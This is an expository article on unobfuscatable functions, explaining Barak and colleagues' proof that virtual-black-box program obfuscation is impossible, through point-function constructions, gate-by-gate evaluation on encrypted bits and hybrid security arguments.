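# Unobfuscatable functions: when a program's code provably reveals more than its answers

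## What it means for code to reveal more than queries

An unobfuscatable function has a secret that anyone can compute quickly from any program for the function, however scrambled, but that nobody can compute quickly by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues built families of such functions from standard cryptographic tools in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). They wanted to settle a question about program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still does its job but nobody can work out how.

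The result depends on the difference between having a program's code and only being able to query it. Someone with query access, or black-box access, can only submit inputs and see outputs. Someone with white-box access has the code, which may be text in a programming language, the wiring of a circuit or the weights of a neural network. White-box access is always at least as useful, because anyone who has the code can also run it. It is much less obvious that the code can still reveal more than queries after an expert has made it as unreadable as possible, or that what it reveals can be about the function itself and not just how it was written.

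### The hope for a one-way compiler

The idea of putting unreadable code to use is as old as public-key cryptography. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) wanted an enciphering procedure E and a deciphering procedure D such that someone could publish E without anyone being able to work out D from it. Their first example, multiplication by a matrix, was too easy to reverse. As a more practical approach, they suggested adding unneeded variables and statements to an enciphering program, then translating it into machine language. They wrote that this required a "one-way compiler", whose work nobody could feasibly undo. E also had to be complicated enough that nobody could identify it from pairs of inputs and outputs.

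For a quarter of a century, obfuscation was a craft without security definitions. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) lists the DVD scrambling system among the practical attempts that attackers broke. *Zero-Knowledge and Code Obfuscation* (Hada, 2000) gave the first definitions. Hada was studying zero-knowledge protocols, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, and showed that if protocols of a certain kind exist, some functions have no secure obfuscator. A year later, Barak, Goldreich and five co-authors proved a negative result from a much more familiar assumption, that one-way functions exist. Their paper appeared at the CRYPTO conference in August 2001, and the full version appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in April 2012.

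### Terms from cryptography

A circuit is a program built from AND, OR and NOT gates, with fixed numbers of input and output bits. It computes a function from n-bit strings to m-bit strings, and any program that computes a given function is an implementation of it. A circuit's running time depends only on its size, so timing reveals nothing else about the circuit. The paper also treats Turing machines, the standard model of a program that accepts inputs of any length. Someone who has a Turing machine's code can run it for a chosen number of steps, so Barak and colleagues keep the comparison fair by letting a querier set a time limit on each query.

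An algorithm, which may toss coins, is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the length of its input. Cryptographers state their results in terms of a security parameter k, which sets the length of keys and secrets. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(k) once k is large enough. For example, 2^−k is negligible. It stays below 1/k^10 from k = 59 onward, and it eventually stays below 1/k^1000 too. An efficient algorithm can repeat an attempt only polynomially many times, so if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the total chance is also negligible.

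A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on a random output. Diffie and Hellman explained the idea with a login system that stores f(PW) instead of the password PW. At each login, the computer applies f to what the user types and compares the result with the stored value. They allowed a million instructions for computing f and hoped that inverting it would take at least 10^30, so that a thief who stole the password file could not recover the passwords. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

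One can build a pseudorandom function (PRF) from a one-way function. A truly random function on k-bit inputs is a table with 2^k independent random entries, too large to store. A PRF imitates such a table with a short key K. Anyone who holds K can compute f_K(x) quickly, but an efficient algorithm that can only query f_K has at most a negligible advantage in distinguishing it from a random table. Hada observed that this guarantee may fail once someone has a program with the key embedded in it. An obfuscator was supposed to solve this problem.

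Private-key encryption lets two people who share a key K exchange messages that nobody else can read. A standard scheme, which Barak and colleagues use in their construction, encrypts a single bit b as

Enc_K(b) = (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b).

Here r is a fresh random string, f_K is a PRF with one-bit outputs, and ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 exactly when its two bits differ. The receiver computes f_K(r) from r and the key, then XORs it with the second half of the ciphertext to recover b. To anyone without the key, f_K(r) looks like a random bit, so the second half of the ciphertext does too. Because r changes each time, two encryptions of the same bit look unrelated. The scheme also withstands a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker obtains encryptions of messages they choose.

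### What an obfuscator would have to do

Barak and colleagues define a circuit obfuscator as a procedure O, possibly randomized, that turns a circuit C into a circuit O(C) and satisfies three conditions.

- Functionality: O(C) computes the same function as C.
- Polynomial slowdown: the size of O(C) is at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C and p is a fixed polynomial.
- Virtual black box (VBB): for every efficient algorithm A there are an efficient algorithm S, the simulator, and a negligible function α such that every circuit C satisfies

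|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

In this inequality, A reads the obfuscated code and outputs a single bit. S^C means that the simulator S can query C but cannot look inside it, and 1^|C| is a string of |C| ones, which gives S the size of the circuit and enough time to work with it. S may depend on A, but the same S must work for every circuit. If the inequality holds, S outputs each bit with almost the same probability by querying C as A does by reading the code.

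The limit on growth keeps the definition from being trivial. Without it, an obfuscator could output the function's full table, which has 2^n rows for a circuit with n input bits. The table would reveal nothing about the original code beyond its output on each input, but it would be too big to use for large n.

Barak's survey illustrates what VBB requires with two small programs. The first prints your credit card number when someone enters 0. No rewriting can hide that number, and VBB does not require hiding it, because the simulator can also enter 0. The second contains the number only in a comment, which does not affect what the program does. A VBB obfuscator must remove the number, along with every subtler trace of how the programmer wrote the code.

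### Four strengths of the definition

Loosely, VBB means that anything one can efficiently compute from the code can also be efficiently computed from queries. Barak and colleagues distinguish four precise meanings of "anything", from the most demanding to the least.

- Indistinguishability: A may output whatever it likes, and S has to produce outputs that no efficient test can tell from those of A.
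- Satisfying a relation: A tries to output something that stands in a given relation to the original program, and S has to succeed about as often.
- Computing a function: as before, but each program has exactly one right answer.
- Computing a predicate: the right answer is a single bit, yes or no.

The definitions based on indistinguishability and on relations both fail when A outputs the code it received. Suppose the relation is "these two programs agree on many randomly chosen inputs". A's copy of C always satisfies it. The simulator would have to write, from queries alone, a program that agrees with C on many random inputs. This is impossible if C computes a pseudorandom function f_K, because a program that predicted f_K at points the simulator never queried would distinguish f_K from a random table. A test for agreement with C therefore also distinguishes the simulator's output from A's.

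Hada had already encountered the copying adversary. One definition in the 2000 paper requires the adversary's output and the simulator's output to look alike even to someone who also sees the obfuscated code. Hada rejected this definition because an adversary can output the code unchanged, and instead defined security against one particular adversary at a time. Barak and colleagues kept the requirement for all adversaries but limited the output to one bit, which is too short to contain a copy of the code.

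They also chose the predicate version because any obfuscator that met one of the stronger requirements would meet this one too. Proving that no obfuscator can meet it therefore rules out all four. They concede that the one-bit definition is too weak for many of the applications people had in mind, but ruling out even a weak definition makes the impossibility result stronger.

In the literature, VBB still refers to more than one of these strengths. Barak's survey for general readers defines it by indistinguishable outputs, while Block (2026), in the advanced cryptography course *CS 594*, uses the one-bit inequality. The impossibility proof covers both definitions.

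### The unobfuscatable circuit ensemble

Barak and colleagues prove that a single family of circuits defeats every obfuscator. Refuting the existence of obfuscators would require only a weaker result, that for each proposed obfuscator there is some circuit on which it fails. An unobfuscatable circuit ensemble consists of a probability distribution H_k over circuits for each k and satisfies three conditions.

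- Efficient computability: an efficient procedure draws a circuit C from H_k, and the size of C is polynomial in k.
- Unlearnability: there is an efficiently computable map π from circuits of the family to bit strings such that π(C), the secret, looks random to anyone who can only query C. For every efficient S,

|Pr[S^C(π(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(z) = 1]| ≤ neg(k),

where C comes from H_k, z is a random string as long as π(C), and neg(k) stands for some negligible function.

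- Reverse-engineerability: there is one efficient algorithm A, the extractor, such that A(C′) = C for every C in the family and every circuit C′ that computes the same function as C.

The unlearnability condition requires that a querier who is given the secret cannot tell it from a random string, which is stronger than requiring that queriers cannot find the secret. The reverse-engineerability condition covers every implementation, including those that no efficient procedure could have found. In the construction, the extractor's running time is roughly quadratic in the implementation's.

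Together the conditions contradict VBB. A reader of the code can run the extractor on O(C), recover C, compute π(C) and output its first bit, which will always be correct. A simulator that matched this reader on every circuit would compute the first bit of π(C) from queries, and could then use that bit to tell π(C) from a random string. The argument holds even if the obfuscator may take unlimited time, only has to work on a nonnegligible fraction of the family, and only has to hide one bit from one reader, both chosen in advance. Barak and colleagues proved that such ensembles exist if one-way functions do.

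The 2001 definition by Barak and colleagues required only a one-bit property π(f) of the function f. An efficient algorithm could compute the bit from any circuit for f, but no efficient querier could guess it with probability better than 1/2 plus a negligible amount. Their full version, completed in 2010 and published in 2012, uses a stronger definition that requires recovery of the entire source circuit.

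### A secret of the function

Deleting a comment from a program doesn't change the function the program computes, so no extractor that works on every implementation could recover the comment. The secret of an unobfuscatable family, by contrast, depends only on the function, which follows from the definition. Suppose two circuits C₁ and C₂ in the family compute the same function. Then C₁ is an implementation of both, so the extractor, run on C₁, must output both C₁ and C₂. This is possible only if they are the same circuit. Each function in the family thus has exactly one source circuit in the family, so the function determines that circuit and anything computed from it, including π(C).

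So in principle, the outputs also determine the secret. A circuit with 100 input bits has 2^100 inputs, or about 1.27 × 10^30, and someone who could query them all would have a table of the whole function, compatible with only one secret. But nobody has time to make that many queries. An implementation contains no facts about the function beyond those in the table, but it is short enough to work on. Barak and colleagues say the essence of all their impossibility proofs is that a program is "a succinct description of the function", and that one can compute on the description or run other programs on it.

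### Functions that queries can learn

This advantage disappears when the querier can also write a program for the function. Hada's example is f_s(x) = x ⊕ s, which XORs its input with a secret string s. A single query with x all zeros returns s, which is all the querier needs to write the program.

No function that is learnable by queries can belong to an unobfuscatable family. Suppose an efficient querier could take any circuit C in such a family and produce a program C′ that computes the same function. The querier could then run the extractor on C′ to obtain C, compute π(C), and compare it with the string under test. The true secret would always match, while a random string of length ℓ would match with probability only 2^−ℓ. This contradicts unlearnability. Learnable functions are the easiest to obfuscate. The obfuscator lets the learning algorithm query the function and publishes the resulting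 program instead of the original code. This satisfies even the most demanding version of the definition, because any querier could have produced the same program.

Such a family must be unlearnable, but not every unlearnable family qualifies. A point function gives a non-zero output on one secret input and zero everywhere else. If the secret is a random 100-bit string, a trillion queries have less than one chance in 10^18 of hitting it. Yet Goldwasser and Kalai note in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that Ran Canetti and Hoeteck Wee had found ways to obfuscate point functions under various complexity assumptions. Barak and colleagues built their unobfuscatable family by pairing a point function with a second program that takes programs as input.

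## Two programs that reveal a secret when one is run on the other

The construction starts with two short programs that contain the same two secret strings. Someone who has the code of both can run one on the other and see a result that almost no one who can only query the programs will see.

### The programs C, D and Z

Choose two strings α and β of k bits each, uniformly at random. The first program, C, is a point function with α as its secret input:

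C(x) = β if x = α, and 0^k otherwise.

The second program, D, takes the text of a program P as its input. It runs P on α and checks whether the result is β:

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

A third program, Z, outputs k zeros on every input. It serves as a comparison because it differs from C on only one of the 2^k possible inputs. Padding makes Z as long as C, so the two can't be told apart by length.

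Matthew Green's blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) describes the pair in terms of passwords. The first program prints a second password if someone enters the first one. The second program contains both passwords. It runs any program it is given with the first password as input, and prints a secret bit if the output is the second password. A footnote adds that the bit doesn't have to be secret, and in the version by Barak and colleagues it is always 1. Whether the bit appears is enough to tell if the other program is C or Z.

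### Running D on C's code

Suppose an obfuscator O scrambles C and D separately, and a reader receives the results, O(C) and O(D). The reader runs O(D) on the text of O(C) and reports the output, without trying to understand either program.

1. O(D) computes the same function as D, so its output is D(O(C)).
2. By the definition of D, this is 1 if O(C) outputs β on input α.
3. O(C) computes the same function as C, so it does output β on input α.
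4. The reader therefore always sees 1.

If the reader receives O(Z) in place of O(C), the program under test outputs k zeros on α. D then outputs 1 only if β happens to be all zeros, which has probability 2^−k. Writing A for the reader's procedure,

Pr[A(O(C), O(D)) = 1] = 1, and Pr[A(O(Z), O(D)) = 1] = 2^−k.

The attack works however the programs are scrambled, because it relies only on each obfuscated program computing the same function as the original. D contains α and β and does the checking, even though its own code is unreadable, so the reader doesn't need to find either value.

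### What a querier sees

A querier has two boxes. One contains either C or Z and accepts k-bit strings, and the other contains D and accepts program texts. The first box gives a non-zero answer only if it contains C and the querier sends it α. The second does so only if the querier sends it a program that outputs β on α.

If every answer so far has been zero, the querier has learned only that some guesses were wrong. For any given coin tosses, the queries it would make if the zeros never stopped form a fixed list that does not depend on α or β. Each string on the list equals α with probability 2^−k. Whatever a program on the list outputs on α, β equals that output with probability at most 2^−k. The probability that any of q queries produces a non-zero answer is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most q/2^k.

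For k = 128 and 2^40 queries (about 1.1 trillion), the bound is 2^40/2^128 = 2^−88, or about 3 × 10^−27. To have an even chance, the querier would need at least 2^127 queries, which would take about 5 × 10^18 years at a trillion queries per second. Someone who has the code needs only to run one program on the other once. The bound would hold even if the querier had unlimited computing power to plan the queries, because it depends only on k and the number of queries.

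This rules out an obfuscator that remains secure when someone sees two of its outputs together. Under VBB security for pairs, some simulator S would have to match A, outputting 1 almost always when the boxes contain C and D, and almost never when they contain Z and D. But S behaves identically in the two cases unless it sends α to the first box. Its probabilities of outputting 1 can therefore differ by at most q/2^k, while A's differ by 1 − 2^−k. With the numbers above, S's gap is at most 2^−88 and A's is 1 − 2^−128.

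In *Advanced Topics in Cryptography*, lecture notes from a course by Shafi Goldwasser and Moni Naor, Kor and Tzur (2009) stress that α and β are random strings chosen after the simulator S. The order matters because a simulator with α written into it could send α to the first box and succeed. The VBB definition excludes this by requiring one simulator to work for all programs.

This proof needs only random strings and a count of queries, whereas the later result for circuits assumes that one-way functions exist.

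### Why the code helps

Barak's doctoral thesis, *Non-Black-Box Techniques in Cryptography*, begins by noting that a program is a finite string of symbols, so another program can take it as input. Most algorithms that take programs as input only run them, and Barak describes a common intuition that nothing else useful can be done with a program. The attack on C and D seems at first to fit this intuition, because D only runs its input on α and the reader only runs D.

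D takes a complete program as input, runs it privately and returns a single bit. The querier cannot give C to D, because they can query the box containing C but do not have its code. They also cannot relay messages between the two boxes, because D never sends out a request for the value of C(α). Such a request would reveal α.

The querier could try to write a substitute for C. After a trillion answers of zero, the obvious guess is Z, which agrees with C on all but one input. D tests that input, so it outputs 0 for Z unless β is all zeros. A program can therefore fail the test even if it is right on a fraction 1 − 2^−k of all inputs. The scrambled code O(C) passes because it is right on every input, and the reader can give all of it to D because its length is only polynomial in k.

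D is essential to this argument, because cryptographers know ways to hide a point function on its own. With D, anyone who has a program for C can show that it is not Z, even if they can't find the input on which the two differ.

### Combining the two programs

The standard definition of an obfuscator concerns one program at a time, so an obfuscator could satisfy it and still be insecure for pairs. Barak and colleagues close this gap with a selector bit. For two functions f₀ and f₁, they define the combination f₀#f₁ by

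(f₀#f₁)(b, x) = f_b(x).

The combined program applies f₀ to x if b is 0 and f₁ to x if b is 1. Let F = C#D and G = Z#D.

Now suppose that a reader has some program F′ that computes the same function as F. An obfuscator may have mixed the two halves so thoroughly that no line of code belongs to just one of them. The reader can still separate them by writing a small wrapper that calls F′ with b fixed at 0. The wrapper and F′ together form a program F′₀ that computes C. The reader then runs F′ with b = 1 on the text of F′₀:

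A(F′) = F′(1, F′₀).

The output is 1 for every implementation of F and 1 with probability 2^−k for an implementation of G. Combining the programs doesn't help a querier, since choosing b in each query is the same as choosing which of two boxes to query. The bound of q/2^k therefore still holds, and no simulator can match the reader. This proves that no obfuscator for Turing machines satisfies the VBB definition.

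A variant in Block's lecture needs no selector bit. It uses a third random string γ and a program P that treats every input both as a string and as a program:

- P(x) = β if x = α;
- P(x) = γ if x, run as a program on α, outputs β;
- P(x) = ⊥ otherwise, where ⊥ stands for "no answer".

If P′ is an obfuscated version of P, the reader runs P′ on the text of P′. Since P′(α) = P(α) = β, that text meets the second condition, so P′ outputs γ and the reader obtains an entire secret string in one step. Each query now has two ways to succeed, because P checks both whether x is α and whether x is a program that maps α to β. Block's bound is therefore 2q/2^k, or 2^−87 for the numbers above.

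*Program Obfuscation*, notes for MIT's *Advanced Topics in Cryptography* (2024), uses a single secret bit in place of γ. Someone who reads the code always finds the bit, while someone who can only query the programs guesses it correctly with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. According to the notes, the proof depends mainly on the fact that Turing machines can take Turing machines as input.

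### Why the programs need time limits

D, as defined above, would never produce an answer if the program it tested ran forever on α. D cannot screen out such programs first, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will stop. Barak and colleagues therefore have D stop after a fixed number of steps, polynomial in k, and output 0 if the program under test has not finished.

D's time limit must be long enough for an obfuscated version of C to finish. Barak and colleagues let C take 10 steps for each bit of its input, which makes 1,280 steps on α when k = 128. Suppose an obfuscator may square running times, so that p(t) = t². O(C) then takes at most 1,280² = 1,638,400 steps on α, and D must allow at least that many. If D takes about as long, O(D) may need the square of that number, about 2.7 × 10^12 steps. (These figures ignore the extra steps one machine takes to run another.)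 The reader's time is therefore about (10k)^4, which is still polynomial in k. An obfuscator with a greater slowdown requires a D with a longer limit, so whoever writes D must know the polynomial p first.

D should also take equally long on all inputs of the same length, for example by idling until a fixed time has passed. Otherwise a querier, who may set a time limit on each query, could submit a program that runs longer when the first bit of its input is 1. Whether D finishes within the limit would then reveal the first bit of α, and k such programs, one for each bit, would reveal all of it.

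Kor and Tzur point out that the proof also depends on how the definition limits slowdown. If the original program halts within t steps on an input x, the obfuscated program must halt within p(t) steps on the same x. A weaker rule might compare only the longest running times of the two programs. The longest running time of F is at least D's limit, T, because someone may submit a program that never stops. Under the weaker rule, an obfuscator could therefore make O(F) take more than T steps on every input, including those with b = 0. D would then always stop its run of F′₀ on α too early and output 0. Raising T would not help, since the obfuscator could slow O(F) down further. The definition's rule for each input prevents this, because the part of O(F) that computes C must stay fast however long the part that computes D takes.

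The reader's running time must be polynomial in the length of the code they receive, so an obfuscator that produced extremely short programs might leave them too little time. But each of the 2^(2k) possible pairs (α, β) gives a different function, and there are fewer than 2^k texts shorter than k bits, so at most a fraction 2^−k of the family can have programs that short.

### The obstacle for circuits

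Circuits are easier to obfuscate than Turing machines, so circuit obfuscators could exist even though Turing-machine obfuscators do not. Given an obfuscator for Turing machines, one could write a machine that emulates a circuit, obfuscate the machine, and turn the result back into a circuit for inputs of the original length. An obfuscator for circuits gives no such method for Turing machines, because a Turing machine must accept inputs of every length and a circuit takes inputs of only one length.

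Circuits need no time limits, but their input length is fixed, so a circuit D with m input bits can test another circuit only if that circuit's description fits into m bits.

When C and D are separate circuits, the designer can make D wide enough to read O(C). If the description of C has 1,000 bits and the obfuscator can at most square that length, O(C) has at most a million bits. A version of D with a million input bits can read it, with padding if O(C) is shorter. Obfuscating D may add gates, but it doesn't change the number of input bits. The attack on two programs therefore works for circuits too, still without any assumption about one-way functions.

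A size problem arises when the designer combines C and D into one circuit F. F contains D, so it needs at least a million input bits. The description of a circuit that reads a million bits is longer than a million bits, and O(F) may be longer still. Fixing the selector bit at 0 gives the reader a circuit for C, but that circuit is essentially as large as O(F), too large for D to read. The reader could try to delete gates that C doesn't need, but the obfuscator may have mixed the two halves so that too few gates can be removed. Adding more input bits to D also makes F bigger, so O(F) is always too large for D to read.

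A single circuit therefore needs a different D, one that can test whether a circuit outputs β on α even when the circuit is too long for D to read. This D must also not reveal α or β to someone who can only query it. Barak and colleagues achieved this by letting someone who has the circuit's code evaluate it gate by gate on encrypted bits.

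## Testing a circuit of any size through encrypted gates

In Barak and colleagues' construction for circuits, the reader keeps the circuit under test instead of sending it to D, and works through it one gate at a time while D computes each gate on encrypted bits. A query to D has to hold the two inputs of a gate or, at the end, the circuit's k output bits, so its length depends on k and not on the number of gates.

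### Statement of the lemma

Barak and colleagues set out what D must do in Lemma 3.6, which they call the technical core of their main results. If one-way functions exist, then for every k and all k-bit strings α and β there is a probability distribution over circuits D with these properties:

- Size: every D has a size polynomial in k, and an efficient algorithm can draw one from α and β.
- Testing: there is one efficient algorithm A that outputs α if it has the code of any circuit C with C(α) = β and can query D.
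- Secrecy: if α, β and D are random, an efficient algorithm that can only query D has a negligible chance of outputting α.

The testing property also covers circuits much longer than D's input, which removes the obstacle. Testing requires the code of C but only queries to D. A reader of an obfuscated program has the code of both, so the lemma is stronger than the attack needs. It also shows that the reader's only advantage over a querier is having a list of C's gates.

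A yes or no from D would be enough to tell C from the all-zero circuit Z. Barak and colleagues have D return α instead because they need α later to recover the source code.

### The parts E, Hom and B

D contains α, β and a key K for the standard encryption scheme, Enc_K(b) = (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b), with decryption written Dec_K. The random string r and the key are each k bits long, so an encrypted bit is k + 1 bits long. D combines three smaller programs.

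E hands out encryptions of the bits of α. If α_i is the i-th bit of α, then

E(i) = Enc_K(α_i).

Hom computes a gate on encrypted bits. It takes two ciphertexts c and d and an operation ⊙, and returns

Hom(c, d, ⊙) = Enc_K(Dec_K(c) ⊙ Dec_K(d)).

B checks for β. It takes k ciphertexts and returns

B(c₁, …, c_k) = α if Dec_K(c_i) = β_i for every i, and 0^k otherwise.

The operation ⊙ can be any function of two bits. The querier specifies it by its truth table, which has four entries, so there are 16 possible operations. These include AND, OR, a NOT that ignores its second input, and two constant operations, one that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1. Barak and colleagues note in a footnote that the constant operations let anyone who can query Hom obtain encryptions of bits of their choice.

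The full program is D = E#Hom#B, where # is the selector from the earlier construction, extended to three programs. For k = 128, a ciphertext has 129 bits, so a query to Hom has 2 × 129 + 4 = 262 bits and a query to B has 128 × 129 = 16,512. With two more bits to select one of the three programs, D has 16,514 input bits, regardless of the size of the circuit under test.

### Evaluating a circuit on an encrypted input

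The algorithm A tests a circuit C in three stages:

1. It queries E once for each bit of α and assigns the k ciphertexts to the input wires of C.
2. It goes through the gates of C in order, starting from the inputs. For each gate, it sends Hom the ciphertexts on the gate's input wires and the gate's type, and assigns the reply to the output wire.
3. It sends B the ciphertexts on the k output wires of C.

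Every ciphertext decrypts to the bit that its wire would carry if C ran on α. E ensures this for the circuit's input wires. If it holds for the wires entering a gate, Hom's reply ensures that it holds for the wire leaving the gate. The output wires therefore hold an encryption of C(α), and B returns α if C(α) = β.

For k = 128 and a circuit with a million gates, A makes 128 queries to E, a million to Hom and one to B. A reader with an obfuscated program F′ answers each query by running F′. If F′ has s gates, the reader makes about s runs of s gates each, so the extractor takes roughly s² steps.

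### A run with two-bit secrets

Let k = 2, α = 10 and β = 01. The circuit

C(x₁, x₂) = (0, x₁ AND NOT x₂)

outputs 01 on input 10 and 00 on the other three inputs, so it is the point function that D is meant to detect. To give every ciphertext in the example its own r, let r have three bits, and let the key K produce these values:

| r | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
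| f_K(r) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reader has the gates of C and makes six queries. The last column shows what each reply decrypts to, which the reader doesn't see.

| Query | Reply | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|
| E(1) | c₁ = (011, 0) | 1 |
| E(2) | c₂ = (110, 1) | 0 |
| Hom(c₂, c₂, NOT) | c₃ = (101, 1) | 1 |
| Hom(c₁, c₃, AND) | c₄ = (000, 0) | 1 |
| Hom(c₁, c₁, constant 0) | c₅ = (010, 1) | 0 |
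| B(c₅, c₄) | 10 | (not encrypted) |

For the AND gate, Hom decrypts c₁ to f_K(011) ⊕ 0 = 1 and c₃ to f_K(101) ⊕ 1 = 1. It computes 1 AND 1 = 1 and encrypts the result with r = 000, which gives (000, f_K(000) ⊕ 1) = (000, 0). In the last query, B decrypts c₅ and c₄ to 0 and 1. These bits match β, so B returns α.

Now suppose that the reader has the all-zero circuit, and that an obfuscator has made it look like C:

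Z(x₁, x₂) = (0, x₂ AND NOT x₂).

Z has the same gates as C and differs in only one wire. The second output is always 0 because a bit and its opposite are never both 1.

| Query | Reply | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|
| E(1) | c₁ = (011, 0) | 1 |
| E(2) | c₂ = (110, 1) | 0 |
| Hom(c₂, c₂, NOT) | c₃ = (101, 1) | 1 |
| Hom(c₂, c₃, AND) | c₆ = (100, 0) | 0 |
| Hom(c₁, c₁, constant 0) | c₅ = (010, 1) | 0 |
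| B(c₅, c₆) | 00 | (not encrypted) |

The AND gate now gives (100, 0) where it gave (000, 0) before. Without the key, nobody can tell that one of these encrypts 0 and the other encrypts 1. But B compares the decrypted outputs, 00, with β and returns zeros.

A reply of zeros could also mean that α is all zeros. To settle this, the reader runs the circuit under test on B's reply. If the circuit is C and passed the test, the reply is α, so the circuit outputs β, whereas Z outputs zeros. As before, the test fails only if β is all zeros.

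With secrets this short, someone without a circuit for C would also succeed. They could use the constant operations to get encryptions of 0 and 1, then send B all four combinations. One would match β, and B would return α. With 128-bit secrets, there are 2^128 combinations, which is too many to try.

### Why Hom does not weaken the encryption

Hom outputs only new encryptions, even though it decrypts whatever anyone sends it. No efficient querier could tell if all of these outputs were encryptions of 0. Barak and colleagues prove this using two standard levels of encryption security. In both, an attacker receives a challenge, which is an encryption of either 0 or 1, and tries to work out which bit was encrypted.

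- In a chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), the attacker can obtain encryptions of any bits they choose.
- In a nonadaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA1), the attacker can also ask for decryptions, but only before the challenge arrives. Katz and Yung (2006), in *Characterization of Security Notions for Probabilistic Private-Key Encryption*, also call this a "lunchtime" attack.

The standard scheme withstands both. Each decryption before the challenge reveals f_K(r) for one r, but the challenge uses a new random r. For k = 128 and 2^40 decryptions, the probability that the attacker has already asked about this r is at most 2^−88. If the attacker hasn't, f_K(r) still hides the bit in the challenge.

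The scheme isn't secure against an adaptive attack (CCA2), in which the attacker can keep requesting decryptions of anything except the challenge. The attacker can flip the last bit of the challenge (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b), ask for the decryption of the result and receive 1 − b. As Brakerski (2018) explains in *Fundamentals of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, every scheme that lets people compute on ciphertexts is insecure against CCA2, but such a scheme can be secure against CCA1.

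CPA security alone would not guarantee that Hom is safe. A designer could modify a CPA-secure scheme so that its decryption procedure outputs the bits of the key when given certain meaningless strings, one bit per string. The scheme would still be CPA-secure, because a CPA attacker cannot ask for decryptions. But anyone could send those strings to Hom and obtain encryptions of the key's bits, which CPA security doesn't cover. CCA1 security excludes such schemes, because a CCA1 attacker can ask for decryptions and would learn the whole key.

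Barak and colleagues prove that encryptions of 0 and of 1 still look alike to someone who can query Hom. They use a hybrid argument, which changes one situation into another through many small steps and shows that nobody can notice any of them.

If an attacker makes at most q queries to Hom, we can define q + 1 versions of Hom, numbered from 0 to q. Version i answers the first i queries correctly and answers every later query with a new encryption of 0. Version q is the real Hom, and version 0 ignores its input.

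Versions i and i − 1 differ only in their reply to query i. If the attacker behaved noticeably differently with one than with the other, a second person could use the attacker to break CCA1 security:

1. They encrypt a bit and give it to the attacker as a challenge. They answer the first i − 1 queries to Hom by decrypting the two ciphertexts, applying the operation and encrypting the result.
2. When query i arrives, they decrypt its ciphertexts and work out the result. If it is 0, both versions would reply in the same way, so they stop and make a fixed guess. If it is 1, they ask for their own challenge and pass it on to the attacker as Hom's reply.
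3. They answer all later queries with encryptions of 0.

The attacker is dealing with version i if the second person's challenge contains 1, and version i − 1 if it contains 0. Any difference in the attacker's behavior between the two versions would therefore help the second person tell which bit the challenge contains. CCA1 security is enough to rule this out, because the second person needs decryptions only before the challenge arrives.

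If each change alters the attacker's behavior with probability at most 2^−88, then 2^40 changes together alter it with probability at most 2^40 × 2^−88 = 2^−48, or about 3.6 × 10^−15.

Once every reply from Hom is an encryption of 0, the attacker could get the same kind of reply from the encryption procedure. The attack is then an ordinary chosen-plaintext attack, so CPA security hides the bit in the challenge. CCA1 security includes CPA security, so the whole argument only needs the scheme to be CCA1-secure.

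### Why queries to D do not reveal α

A querier of D can use E and B as well as Hom. To show that they still can't find α, Barak and colleagues change D in two ways that an efficient querier has a negligible chance of noticing. After the changes, D contains no information about α. For now, suppose that E and Hom use fresh randomness for each query.

The first change makes B return zeros on every input. Only B uses β, which is independent of α and K. The k ciphertexts in a query to B decrypt to a single k-bit string, so each query tests one guess. This is true even if the querier doesn't know what they are guessing. For example, they could send B the ciphertexts they received from E, which tests whether β equals α. By the same counting argument as for the original pair of programs, q queries find β with probability at most q/2^k. This step uses no property of the encryption.

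The second change makes E return encryptions of 0 in place of encryptions of α's bits. Another hybrid argument replaces E's replies one at a time. Hom keeps working correctly throughout, so CPA security is not enough, and each replacement relies instead on the claim that encryptions of 0 and 1 look alike even to someone who can query Hom. There are at most as many replacements as queries to E, so their total effect is negligible.

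No part of the changed D depends on α, so the querier outputs α with probability 2^−k, the same as guessing without any queries. With the real D, this probability is at most negligibly higher.

Unlike the bound for the original pair, this argument works only if the querier is efficient. A querier with unlimited computing power could find the key from the new D by querying Hom for 200 encryptions of 0, each of which reveals the value of f_K at one point, and then trying all 2^128 keys. A wrong key would typically match all 200 values with probability about 2^−200, so almost certainly only the right key would fit. The querier could then decrypt E's outputs and read α.

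The proof assumes that one-way functions exist because its encryption scheme requires them. Barak and colleagues note that CCA1-secure private-key schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do. Katz and Yung compared 18 definitions of security for private-key encryption and found that the attacker's ability to mount a chosen-plaintext attack determines whether a definition requires one-way functions. A querier of D can mount such an attack through Hom's constant operations.

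### Removing the coin tosses

E and Hom need a random r for each reply, but D must be an ordinary circuit that always gives the same output for the same input. The solution is a second pseudorandom function with its own key, K′. It takes the entire query x as input and produces as many bits as D would need coin tosses:

D′(x) = D(x; f_K′(x)).

The part after the semicolon replaces the coin tosses, so the queries that appear in both runs of the example received identical replies.

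To a querier, each new query seems to get new coin tosses, and a repeated query gets the same reply as before. If a querier could find α noticeably more often with D′ than with a D that tosses coins, this difference would distinguish f_K′ from a random table. To test a function, one would choose α, β and K, answer the queries as D would with coin tosses taken from that function, and see whether the querier finds α. This step uses the security of the pseudorandom function and doesn't depend on the encryption.

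Letting the querier supply r would expose α. In the example, E(1) returned (011, 0). If the querier could ask Hom to encrypt 0 with r = 011, they would receive (011, 1) and learn that f_K(011) = 1. The first bit of α would then be 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. Barak and colleagues have to work around this problem for implementations that make mistakes, because there the reader needs to re-randomize queries.

### How Hom differs from fully homomorphic encryption

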